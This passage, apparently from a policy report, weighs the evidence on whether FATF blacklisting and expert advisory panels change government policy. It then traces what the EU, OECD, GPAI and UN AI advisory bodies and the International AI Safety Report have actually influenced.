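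In 2009 none of the listed countries had a strong law, while about 20 per cent of the countries that FATF never listed did. Some large unlisted economies, including Germany and Brazil, then took longer to adopt one than many listed countries did.

Morse's explanation depends on banks. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen customers, and these fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. Banks have no agreed way to measure how risky a whole country is, so they use the FATF list because it is convenient. They delay payments to listed countries, charge more, or withdraw. Local banks then press their own government to pass the law. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pressed for the law, because transfers had become more expensive. Her *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) calls this "market enforcement".

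The comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the list itself. FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, tells them what to fix and removes them once they have fixed it, so they often have to pass a new law to get off the list. FATF also monitors listed countries closely and gives them detailed instructions, which might have had some effect without any publicity. But some unlisted countries changed their laws to avoid being named, which would make the comparison understate the list's effect. The gap is still so large that it is hard to believe listing had no effect on legislation.

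### Does listing cost a country money?

The evidence on bank behaviour is weaker. The largest estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper that does not represent the IMF's official view. Its quarterly data cover 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, but gaps reduced the main analysis to 81, of which FATF had grey-listed 28.

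A country in economic trouble may lose foreign investment whether or not FATF lists it. To allow for this, Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They applied it to 2,842 candidate variables, including combinations of interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings, and kept those that helped predict either capital flows or a listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding those variables constant.

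Capital inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP around the time of a listing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 per cent. For comparison, only a quarter of emerging economies had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. Grey-listing accounted for only about 0.7 per cent of the observations. The estimate also depends on the time window. It covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and a window of one quarter gives a fall of 4.8 per cent. Kida and Paetzold measured domestic conditions with a year's delay, so a scandal or political crisis in the same months as a listing could distort the estimate. They also found money leaving countries a few quarters before the announcement,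 perhaps because investors foresaw the listing or were reacting to the problems that led to it.

Lagarda and Verastegui, economists at the Inter-American Development Bank, tried to separate the effect of the announcement from that of earlier events. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, mainly in emerging and developing economies. Comparing flows just before and just after publication showed a similar drop, of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

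Others have found no effect. Morse's study, as summarised by Kida and Paetzold, found that bank lending fell by 15 to 16 per cent, but missing data had left only ten listed countries in her sample. When other political scientists reran her model with 47 listed countries and 88 that had never been listed, the fall shrank to about 2 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no reliable harm to direct investment, foreign purchases of shares and bonds, or World Bank aid. They pointed out that banks consult many competing lists and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers.

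Based on these results, the true cost could be anywhere from very little to several per cent of GDP. Even if it is small, the lists could still work, because governments pass laws to avoid the harm they expect. This pressure lasts only as long as governments and local banks keep expecting that harm.

Banks' caution has hurt some countries. Morse says that Caribbean countries which once had four or five international banks now often have one, and that for a time no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. She attributes this partly to the cost of anti-money-laundering checks and partly to other banking rules.

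### Do countries comply only on paper?

A government can pass a law in a few months and never enforce it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states are compliant or largely compliant with FATF's recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked files showed that bankers at HSBC in Switzerland had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. Another leak, the Panama Papers, showed that banks and law firms around the world had routinely broken the rules.

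Field experiments also support the objection. Researchers have posed as customers with suspicious backgrounds and asked banks and other firms for their services. Many of these firms failed to make the checks the law required, and Nershi notes that wealthy countries were among the worst performers. The experiments are stronger evidence than the leaks because the researchers chose whom to approach and did not depend on what happened to become public.

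FATF has tried to respond in its latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, by putting more emphasis on whether a country's system works. But evaluators do not agree on what an effective system looks like, and nobody has good figures on how much money criminals launder. Terrorist attacks are easier to count. Morse says they become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law against terrorist financing, but warns that such countries may have been taking other precautions at the same time.

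A government can get poor results even when it is sincerely trying to comply. Federici, in *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations*, examined reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico and argues that weak domestic institutions are a cause of failure, though evaluators treat them as background. A country with slow courts may pass every recommended law and still convict few launderers. Listing it again would put more pressure on its government but would not give it more judges.

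Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) point out in *Do Things Fall Apart?* that few researchers have studied political bias in how the Financial Action Task Force decides which countries to list. Morse's examples of listed countries include Greece, Turkey and the Philippines, all allies of the United States, so the list is not used only against American rivals. But the United States has never been on it, although leaks have shown that its laws on trusts and property help people hide money there.

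### What an advisory panel lacks

Neither the ozone scientists nor the FATF evaluators can change national rules themselves. Their work has effect because governments have agreed in advance to make a decision after reading it. Ozone assessments lead to a review of the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and bad FATF ratings can put a country on one of FATF's lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

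Both systems also put pressure on countries that would prefer to stay out. The ozone treaty restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, and FATF's standards affect non-members through banks. Critics of an advisory panel can ignore it without consequence. No rule requires governments to decide anything after the UN's AI panel reports, and a country faces no penalty for missing the Global Dialogue.

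Both bodies also measure something definite. Ozone officials count tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, and FATF evaluators check whether a law exists. FATF's assessments became much less certain when they moved from checking laws to judging results, and grading countries on how safe their AI is could run into the same problem.

### Should AI governance copy the Financial Action Task Force?

Wagman (2026) makes the fullest recent argument for doing so in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. She chaired FATF's risk group and has since founded Integria AI. She rejects the usual comparison with nuclear arms control because states built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, while private companies develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure. She considers banks a closer comparison because they compete across borders and none can contain their shared risks alone.

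Her plan begins with broad commitments on risks that governments already agree about. Governments would turn these commitments into criteria based on outcomes, because detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. Independent panels with members from government and industry would then assess states and companies. Those that met the criteria would gain trust and market access, and the rest would face rising costs. Shankar makes a related proposal for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*.

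Wagman is right that FATF needed no treaty, which is an advantage when many governments resist binding rules on AI. The IPS Journal article that also uses FATF as an example adds a useful idea from the OECD's anti-bribery work, "functional equivalence", which lets countries use different laws if the results are comparable. Evaluators could then judge American and European rules by the same criteria without asking either side to adopt the other's legal system.

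FATF was set up quickly, but it took 11 years to publish its first list, and most strong laws on terrorist financing came more than 20 years after its founding. Wagman herself cites estimates that AI could surpass humans in most fields as early as 2030. An AI version of FATF would need to evaluate countries every year or two, and start listing them almost at once, to have much influence before then.

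It would also need someone to do what banks do. Cloud companies and chip suppliers are the obvious candidates, because developers cannot train frontier models without large amounts of computing power. A cloud company could, for example, refuse to host large training runs for customers from a listed country. Banks make such checks because regulators fine them if they do not, but no comparable international standard requires cloud companies to make them. Governments would have to create that requirement first, and Wagman does not explain who would impose the "escalating costs" she wants.

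The biggest difficulty is that such a list might have little influence on the countries where companies build frontier AI. Morse found that the countries that relied most on cross-border banking changed their laws fastest. Many were small or middle-sized economies that needed foreign banks more than the banks needed them. Frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China, which have the chips, the cloud companies and the large home markets. An AI list might therefore push Panama or Kenya to pass a model-testing law but do little to change American or Chinese rules. Wagman hopes that the G20 would add pressure, but she accepts that an understanding between Washington and Beijing is essential. Governments have found that agreement harder to reach than any other.

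Countries could also comply only on paper, earning good ratings for their laws even if their regulators lacked the staff to examine any models. Evaluators could easily check whether a country requires companies to report serious incidents or lets its regulator inspect developers. They would find it much harder to judge whether the country's models are safe, which the British testing institute says its own evaluations cannot certify.

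The ozone treaty fits frontier AI better in some ways. A few companies build the most capable models, just as a few made CFCs, and their engineers know things that outsiders do not. But there are serious differences. No safer substitute does everything a frontier model does, and computing power is a much rougher measure of danger than tonnes of CFC-12 were of ozone damage.

The treaty's review clause would be easier to copy than its phase-out. Governments that signed the Paris Call could, for instance, promise to revise their common evaluation framework within six months of each major scientific assessment, or publish their reasons for leaving it unchanged. They could make this promise without China or the United States, and before knowing what the scientists will find. But they would first need a framework with definite requirements to tighten, as the ozone negotiators had when they agreed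 on a freeze and two cuts before the first panel reported.

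## What do studies find about expert advice and policy?

When a government changes a rule a year after a panel publishes a report, researchers can't tell whether the report caused the change unless they know what the government would have done without it. They can find this out by randomly choosing who receives the advice. Few have done so with real policies, and none of the experiments described here involved an international panel. The best evidence comes from towns and cities, while studies of international bodies have to use weaker methods.

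### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention held in October and November 2016 for those about to start a four-year term. The mayors came from towns with 5,000 to 100,000 residents. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 could attend the rest of the convention but were not invited to this session.

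A local instructor explained to the mayors how towns can use letters to remind residents to pay their taxes. She showed them a sample letter and described several randomised trials, in which researchers had sent letters to some taxpayers and not to others. The main result she gave was a 12 per cent rise in tax compliance. She said an effective letter states the deadline, mentions possible fines or audits, and tells residents that most people pay on time. The mayors took home a printed summary.

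Interviewers phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had received an invitation. In the uninvited group, 32 per cent of towns used some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. The estimate was similar whether it was based on answers from mayors or from tax officials, who had less reason to please the researchers.

Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, and they tended to be younger and better educated than those who stayed away. Comparing the two groups would have mixed the effect of the session with these existing differences. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, and divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in attendance. This gave an effect of 10 points on those who attended, or about four points across the whole invited group. The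 10-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 local officials, most of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their town. They then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, these officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the study's result. They gave more weight to large studies, though less than statistical theory would suggest, and showed no sign of discounting results they disliked. But about a quarter did not change their estimates, and the researchers measured beliefs only minutes after the officials had seen the evidence.

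#### From mayors to national governments

Brazilian mayors resemble national leaders in that voters elect them directly and they have considerable power over local policy. They showed that politicians will give up time to hear about research and sometimes act on it.

The policy was easy to accept, though. Reminder letters cost little, provoke little political opposition and bring in money that mayors want. A government considering strict rules for AI developers has to deal with companies that would bear the cost, and often with a divided parliament. Telling ministers about research may have little effect if they already know about the problem and disagree about who should pay to solve it.

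The mayors also heard about a specific measure, with evidence that it worked and a sample to copy. Many scientific panels may not provide this, since those with a "non-prescriptive" mandate mainly describe problems and options. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that the mayors would have responded just as well to a recommendation with no research behind it.

### Which tested ideas did American cities keep?

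Hjort and colleagues studied one policy that had worked elsewhere, while DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) could compare ideas that had worked with ideas that had failed. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, they followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. The team uses behavioural science to improve public services. The trials tested small changes to letters, emails and other messages. In one, a city sent some drivers a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines to see whether more of them would pay.

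Cities kept using the new message after only 20 of the 73 trials (27 per cent), although conditions for adoption were unusually good. The messages were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the evidence came from the cities' own residents.

The trial results made surprisingly little difference to which messages cities kept. Cities kept 30 per cent of the messages that had a statistically significant benefit, and 25 per cent of those that had no benefit or made things worse. They kept 38 per cent of the messages in the top third by size of effect, compared with 17 per cent in the bottom third, but with so few trials, that difference could be due to chance.

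Whether a city was already sending a similar message before the trial mattered much more. Cities kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases when they were already sending a similar message, but in only 6 of 52 when the message was new. Changing the wording of an existing letter is easy, but somebody has to take on the job of sending a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 researchers, government workers and others to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected a gap of 11 percentage points between existing and new messages, but the actual gap was 55.

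Departments that already sent letters may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. But the gap remained among trials within the same city, so it does not simply reflect better-run cities. It was also similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Forgetfulness was probably not the main reason, because staff were right in 14 of the 15 cases where they recalled a trial's result.

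DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages. The employees put more weight on support from their leaders than on money or training, and considered stronger evidence one of the least helpful options. An advisory panel may therefore have more success when it suggests improvements to something officials already do, such as an existing safety test, than when its advice requires a new office. It may also need a minister or senior official who will make the change a priority.

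If the cities had adopted every effective message, outcomes such as the share of people paying a fine would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points across the trials. Because the cities did not adopt all of them, the actual improvement was about 0.9 points.

### Case studies of scientific assessments

Researchers have mostly compared cases to study why governments use some international assessments and ignore others. The best-known example, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003), argues that scientific work is more likely to be effective when its users consider it salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. It drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on communication during eruptions.

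Cash, Clark and colleagues had developed the argument in an earlier paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), with cases on American water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. They also mention the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was written for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. The scientists chose the wrong questions, so the assessment did not give those governments information they needed for their decisions, and they largely ignored it. Cash and colleagues conclude that a report needs a minimum level of salience, credibility and legitimacy, because a high level of two cannot make up for too little of the third.

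The US national assessment of climate change handled conflicts between the three qualities by dividing the work into stages. Regional groups of people affected by climate change helped set the agenda at the start, and experts did more of the analysis later.

This research explains failures better than it predicts success. Salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements that users make, and Cash and colleagues note that people are more likely to credit a report with these qualities when others already have. A government that has used a report will probably tell an interviewer that it was relevant and fair. The researcher then has trouble telling whether the government used the report because of those qualities or whether using it improved the report's reputation. Researchers would have more convincing evidence if they rated a group of new assessments before anyone knew which ones governments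 would follow.

Other researchers have since applied the same ideas elsewhere. For example, *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses qualitative evidence to examine how the design of these committees affects their advice. It starts from the same three qualities, with "quality" in place of credibility, so it does not independently test whether they are the right ones.

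### Why citations are weak evidence

Another method is to count how often laws, strategies and other policy documents cite scientific work. This lets researchers cover thousands of documents, but a citation does not show why an official included it. The official may have chosen the policy first and looked for a respectable source afterwards. A ministry may cite a report to reject its advice, or copy the reference from an older document that nobody has read closely.

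Citation counts also miss real influence. A Brazilian town that copied the sample tax letter had no reason to name the research behind it. A department in one American city stopped sending the text hearing reminders it had tested in a trial, but later used similar wording in texts about another kind of legal notice. A search for references to the trial might have missed the later use.

Advice can also influence policy slowly. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* distinguishes between research that directly influences a decision and ideas that gradually become part of how officials think. According to the article, so many things affect a decision that the direct effect of any one piece of research is difficult to demonstrate. Gradual influence is even less likely to leave a citation. Citations are most useful as leads that can show a researcher which drafts and meetings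 to examine.

### What enforcement adds

Even when advice helps to produce an international agreement, the agreement may not work. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and combined the results of the 82 better ones. The team found the studies by searching 11 databases and checking 24,096 records, according to the project leader's article for Democracy Without Borders.

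Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that treaties on trade and finance were the consistent exception to the claim in its title. In other areas, treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better than those without, and the paper suggests that using enforcement more could improve environmental agreements, among others. The ozone treaty, with its trade restrictions, fits this pattern.

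Treaties may also work through means other than enforcement. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary that discusses the findings, says Hoffman and colleagues also think successful treaties work by changing what governments regard as normal behaviour. An advisory body could contribute to that without any power to punish.

Treaties with enforcement may also succeed for reasons other than the enforcement. Governments choose which treaties to join and which penalties to accept, and they may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply. Such treaties would then have better results even if nobody ever used the penalties.

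### The missing comparison case

Advisory panels raise the same problem, because governments often appoint them when already worried and inclined to act. The governments that founded the IPCC, for instance, were already considering a climate treaty. When action follows, the panel's report may have caused it, or the same worries may have led to both the panel and the action.

Governments that appoint expert panels may already be more inclined to act, so a higher rate of bans among them isn't proof that the panels made a difference. In a hypothetical group of 20 countries, farmers use a pesticide that might be dangerous. Ten worried governments appoint panels, and eight of them later ban the pesticide. The other ten governments are less concerned and appoint no panels, and only two of them ban it. The ban rate is 80 per cent with panels and 20 per cent without, but if the eight worried governments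 would have banned the pesticide anyway, the panels had no effect on the number of bans.

Comparing countries with and without panels can also understate the effect of advice. A government may appoint a panel to postpone a decision it does not want to make. Countries with panels would then act less often than the others, and the advice would look useless even if it had made some reluctant governments act sooner.

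The Brazilian experiment shows how misleading it can be to look only at people who received advice. If the mayors who attended the session would otherwise have acted like the uninvited ones, about 42 per cent of their towns ended up using reminders, but about three-quarters of those would have done so without the session. Someone who looked only at the towns whose mayors attended might have credited the session with all of these cases.

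International panels are harder to study because every government can read the same report on the same day. A panel could copy the Brazilian design by offering detailed briefings to a random half of interested governments first and to the rest a year or two later. But there are fewer than 200 countries, so the margin of error would be about three times as wide as in Brazil, and the experiment would detect only very large effects.

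A policy change soon after a panel's report is slightly better evidence of the report's influence if governments agreed on the reporting date years in advance, as they did under the ozone treaty. Governments then cannot order the report just to justify a decision they have already made, although they may still have been planning the change.

### A four-step test for influence

Where nobody can run an experiment, a researcher can still trace how officials reached a particular decision. Political scientists call this process tracing. A claim that advice changed a decision should meet four conditions:

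1. **The recommendation came first.** It must be older than the decision and the drafts that led to it. If a panel may not make recommendations, a specific finding can take their place.
2. **The decision-maker used it.** Minutes, emails, drafts or interviews should show that the people in charge knew about the advice and took it into account. A copy in the ministry's library is not enough.
3. **The decision matches it in detail.** An unusual definition, number or deadline is much better evidence than a shared general aim such as making AI safer.
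4. **Other causes do not explain it equally well.** A researcher should look for election promises, scandals, pressure from other countries and similar advice from someone else.

The last condition is usually the hardest to meet. The American cities kept using some messages that had failed in their trials. In those cases, the trial came first, city staff took part in it, and the cities kept the message they had tested, but the trial's result could hardly have been their reason for keeping it.

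#### Applying the test in Brazil

The session on tax reminders took place in late 2016, and the interviews followed in 2018. A town that used reminders in 2018 could have started before the session, so the dates alone do not prove that the advice came first. But Hjort and colleagues had chosen whom to invite at random, so towns that already used reminders should have been about equally common among the invited and the uninvited. Those towns therefore do not explain the later difference between the two groups.

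There is also reasonable evidence that the towns used the information. When the interviewers asked how well reminders work, answers from towns whose mayors had attended were about 20 per cent closer to the figure the instructor had given. This was also true of tax officials, so the information had apparently spread beyond the mayors. But the interviewers asked long after the session, and nobody recorded what officials believed when they decided to send the letters.

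The session also made towns more likely to use each of the three features the instructor had recommended. The line telling residents that most people pay on time is the clearest sign that towns followed the advice, because few uninvited towns used it. Without advice, a town is less likely to think of that line than to print a deadline.

Random invitations rule out most other causes, such as a national tax campaign, because these would have affected both groups. Hjort and colleagues also found that the session had no effect on two policies it had not promoted, online purchasing by the town and financial rewards for paying taxes, so it had not simply made mayors keener on reform in general. It may still have worked by reminding them that tax letters exist, rather than by persuading them with research.

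The claim therefore passes the test for the group as a whole, although it is unclear whether the evidence or the suggestion persuaded the mayors. The claim is much weaker for any one town. If a mayor attended and the town now sends reminders, there is only about a one in four chance that the session made the difference, under the same assumption as before. To make a good case for that town, a researcher would need to know that it sent no reminders before the convention and check whether a neighbouring town or a consultant had suggested them. It would also help to find an email in which the mayor passed the printed summary to the tax office, or a first draft copied from the sample letter.

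## What have AI advisory bodies changed so far?

Two expert groups formed in 2018, one at the European Commission and one at the OECD, have had the clearest influence on AI policy, and parts of what they wrote are now law. The UN's advisory body, formed in 2023, helped bring about new UN institutions, although governments scaled back several of its proposals. The two scientific reports are much more recent, and officials have so far quoted them more than they have acted on them.

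### The European Union's expert group

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society groups rather than member governments. In April 2019 they published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Two months later they added 33 recommendations on policy and investment. The group finished in July 2020 with a checklist that companies could use to assess their own systems.

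The ethics guidelines from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI were voluntary, but European Commission officials used them when drafting the AI Act. In the memorandum attached to the 2021 proposal, the officials wrote that they had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Legislators also cited the guidelines by name in recital 27 of the final law, adopted in 2024.

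Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must build in human oversight, manage the quality of their data, keep records, and make the system accurate and robust. Each duty has a counterpart among the seven requirements, but legislators left environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes. The group's second document also called for a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals, and the AI Act bans social scoring.

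The group passes the first three steps of the test comfortably, but the fourth limits how much credit it can take. The EU would probably have passed an AI law without the experts, because Ursula von der Leyen had promised one before she took office as Commission president in 2019. The Act's system of checks comes from older EU law on product safety. The experts did much to determine what developers of high-risk systems must do, but they had finished their work well before legislators added rules for general-purpose models, after ChatGPT appeared.

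It helped that the Commission had asked for the text and could turn it into a legislative proposal. Few international panels advise an institution in that position.

### The OECD's definition of AI

In 2018, the OECD also convened an expert group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times in six months and did preparatory work for the OECD's AI Principles, which 42 countries adopted in May 2019. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

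The OECD's definition of an AI system is much easier to trace into law than general principles such as transparency, which almost every government claims to support. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by humans. The US Congress used almost the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021.

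The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques, including statistical methods that few people would call AI. OECD governments revised their definition in November 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on the Act the following month. The definition in the final law follows the OECD's closely. Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and list the same four outputs: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention uses nearly the same sentence.

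The wording is so close that EU legislators very likely took it from the OECD definition. They also say in recital 12 that they wanted to stay close to the work of international organisations. But many EU governments belong to the OECD and revised its definition while they were negotiating their own law, so they probably helped to write the text that they then copied.

A definition settles which systems a law covers, but does not by itself oblige companies to do anything. Legislators needed one anyway, and companies preferred the same one everywhere. Similarly, the American cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied kept new wording most often when they already had a letter to put it in.

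### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France first planned the Global Partnership on AI as an international panel inspired by the IPCC. When it started work in June 2020, it was a looser partnership of 15 members, including the United States, India and the EU. Experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The OECD hosted the secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts. The partnership grew to 29 members but never included China.

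Experts at the Global Partnership on AI wrote reports and ran projects, but none of this work appears to have had the influence of the OECD's definition of AI, which legislators in several places copied. Members had not promised to act on the reports, and the OECD already had its own experts on many of the same subjects. In July 2024, governments merged the partnership with the OECD's AI work under the partnership's name, creating a group of 44 members.

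Scholefield and colleagues list the OECD principles, the Global Partnership and the UN's advisory body among the efforts that many researchers consider insufficient, because much of this work relies on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The criticism fits the partnership well but is less fair to the OECD group, whose broad principles came with one precise sentence that legislators could use.

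### Seven recommendations to the UN

António Guterres appointed the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. In September 2024 they published seven recommendations in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.

UN officials trace the institutions that followed to this body. Minkara calls the scientific panel "the direct product" of its recommendation. Guterres said in his speech at the Geneva dialogue that the advisory body had called for the world to govern AI together and that the Global Digital Compact then "gave us the mandate".

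The final report came out three days before governments adopted the Compact, much too late to affect a text they had been negotiating for months. The interim report of December 2023 came early enough, and it already called for regular expert assessments like the IPCC's. The advisory body helped bring this idea into UN negotiations, but others had proposed such a panel before, including the executives and researchers behind IPAIS in October 2023.

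#### What governments created

Governments kept the scientific panel but gave it a smaller role than the advisory body had proposed. The advisory body wanted an annual report, a quarterly research digest, and extra reports when new risks emerged, but the UN General Assembly requires only the annual report. Governments added the explicit limit to non-military AI in the draft of 24 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

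The second recommendation was a policy dialogue twice a year, but governments agreed to meet only once a year. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a stronger option they had considered, a "Plenary on AI". This permanent offshoot of the General Assembly would have met twice a year, discussed the panel's work and given it input. Governments dropped it from the final resolution, though the panel's co-chairs still answer to the Assembly.

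The advisory body also proposed a network of centres to train people and help countries use and govern AI. By July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports. In November the network had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The number of centres is a poor measure of how many officials have learned to test a model.

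#### What they weakened or left unfunded

A global fund for AI is the best documented of the seven proposals, but it has no money. In the Compact, governments asked Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and equipment in poorer countries, and told him to take the advisory body's recommendations into account. He proposed a fund and said he would urge the General Assembly to establish it, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the initial target is about $3 billion, but that the declaration from the Bridgetown summit named no donors. The proposal would pass most of the four-step test, but it has not yet led to a decision.

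Governments were less interested in the other three proposals. The advisory body wanted an exchange where the organisations that write AI standards could compare and coordinate their work. The Compact encouraged these organisations to cooperate, and the ITU and its partners opened an online database of standards in 2025. A proposed global framework for AI training data became a UN working group on data governance in general. The body also asked for a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat, but the UN instead has an office that covers digital technology as a whole.

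Governments mostly accepted recommendations that required little of them and left them free to act as they chose. The advisory body did not really test how much more they would have accepted, since it considered an international AI agency with enforcement powers but decided not to recommend one yet.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies, so evidence of its influence would have to be a rule that reflects one of its findings. It came too late to influence the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had agreed on the Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models in December 2023, five months before the interim report was published.

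The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet those duties, is a better candidate. It came out in July 2025, six months after the first full report. The code singles out four risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The report covers all four, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs it, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

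The shared list of risks is weaker evidence of the report's influence than it looks, because the code could have drawn on other sources. Recital 110 of the AI Act already mentioned most of these dangers, and leading companies had similar lists in their own safety policies. Bengio would also have brought the same views to the drafting if he had never written the report. An early draft of the code that took an unusual threshold or test from the report would be much better evidence.

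California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, suggests that international advisory bodies can also influence policy more indirectly. Its drafters drew on a report by experts whom the governor had asked for advice, and those experts cited the International AI Safety Report among many other sources. The law's transparency rules draw much more directly on the Californian report than on the international one.

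The summits have had even fewer traceable effects. The Paris summit took place in February 2025, a few weeks after the first full report, and its final statement set no rules for frontier models. Britain refused to sign the statement, partly because it did not address national security enough. The New Delhi summit, about two weeks after the second edition, produced no binding rules either. The summit dates served as deadlines for the reports, but governments were not committed to making any decision after reading them.

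Some governments promote the report. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the findings and names Liming Zhu of the national science agency as the country's representative on the advisory panel. Officials evidently consider the report worth reading, but presenting its findings is not the same as using them in policy.

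### The UN panel's first report

The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, so governments had less than five months to respond by the Bridgetown summit. The panel's co-chairs described the report as a common baseline of evidence for every government, according to Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded in Montreal. If governments use it that way, its findings should appear in their later joint documents.

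#### Geneva, July

The panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before.

The meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, summarized the discussion. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging: AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in computing power, skills and institutions persist; human rights need protection, especially those of children; and no government or company can govern AI alone.

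One phrase from the co-chairs, that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone", resembles the panel's argument that poorer countries need more than access to other people's models. But the advisory body had made capacity a priority two years earlier, and developing countries have long asked for help with it. None of the four areas covers the panel's firmest point about governance, that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models.

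Part of the problem may be how the meeting worked. Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the Geneva discussions on safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complain that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks with no structured way to talk to each other. They want the UN to create a formal channel from the panel into the negotiations before the next dialogue, and a trust fund so that poorer countries and organisations can take part.

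The co-chairs of the May 2027 dialogue, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, started in October, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They must negotiate "common understandings" with governments, and those will be a better test of the panel's influence than a summary by two ambassadors.

#### The Security Council, September

France convened a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. Speaking as the panel's co-chair, Bengio told members that "the dangers are real and imminent". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked governments to cooperate. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for continuous improvement of regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, while the American representative rejected global rules.

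The Indian Express reported these speeches but no decision. Council members had heard the panel's warning from the person best placed to give it, which meets part of the second step but none of the later ones. They had held meetings on AI in 2023 and 2024, before the panel existed, so its report cannot have put the subject on their agenda.

#### Bridgetown, November

The panel came closest to shaping an appeal to governments at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. It held its second meeting alongside the summit (WAM, *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety*, 2026). Guterres cited its first report in his speech. He said that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities" and that wider use therefore required stronger safeguards, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*.

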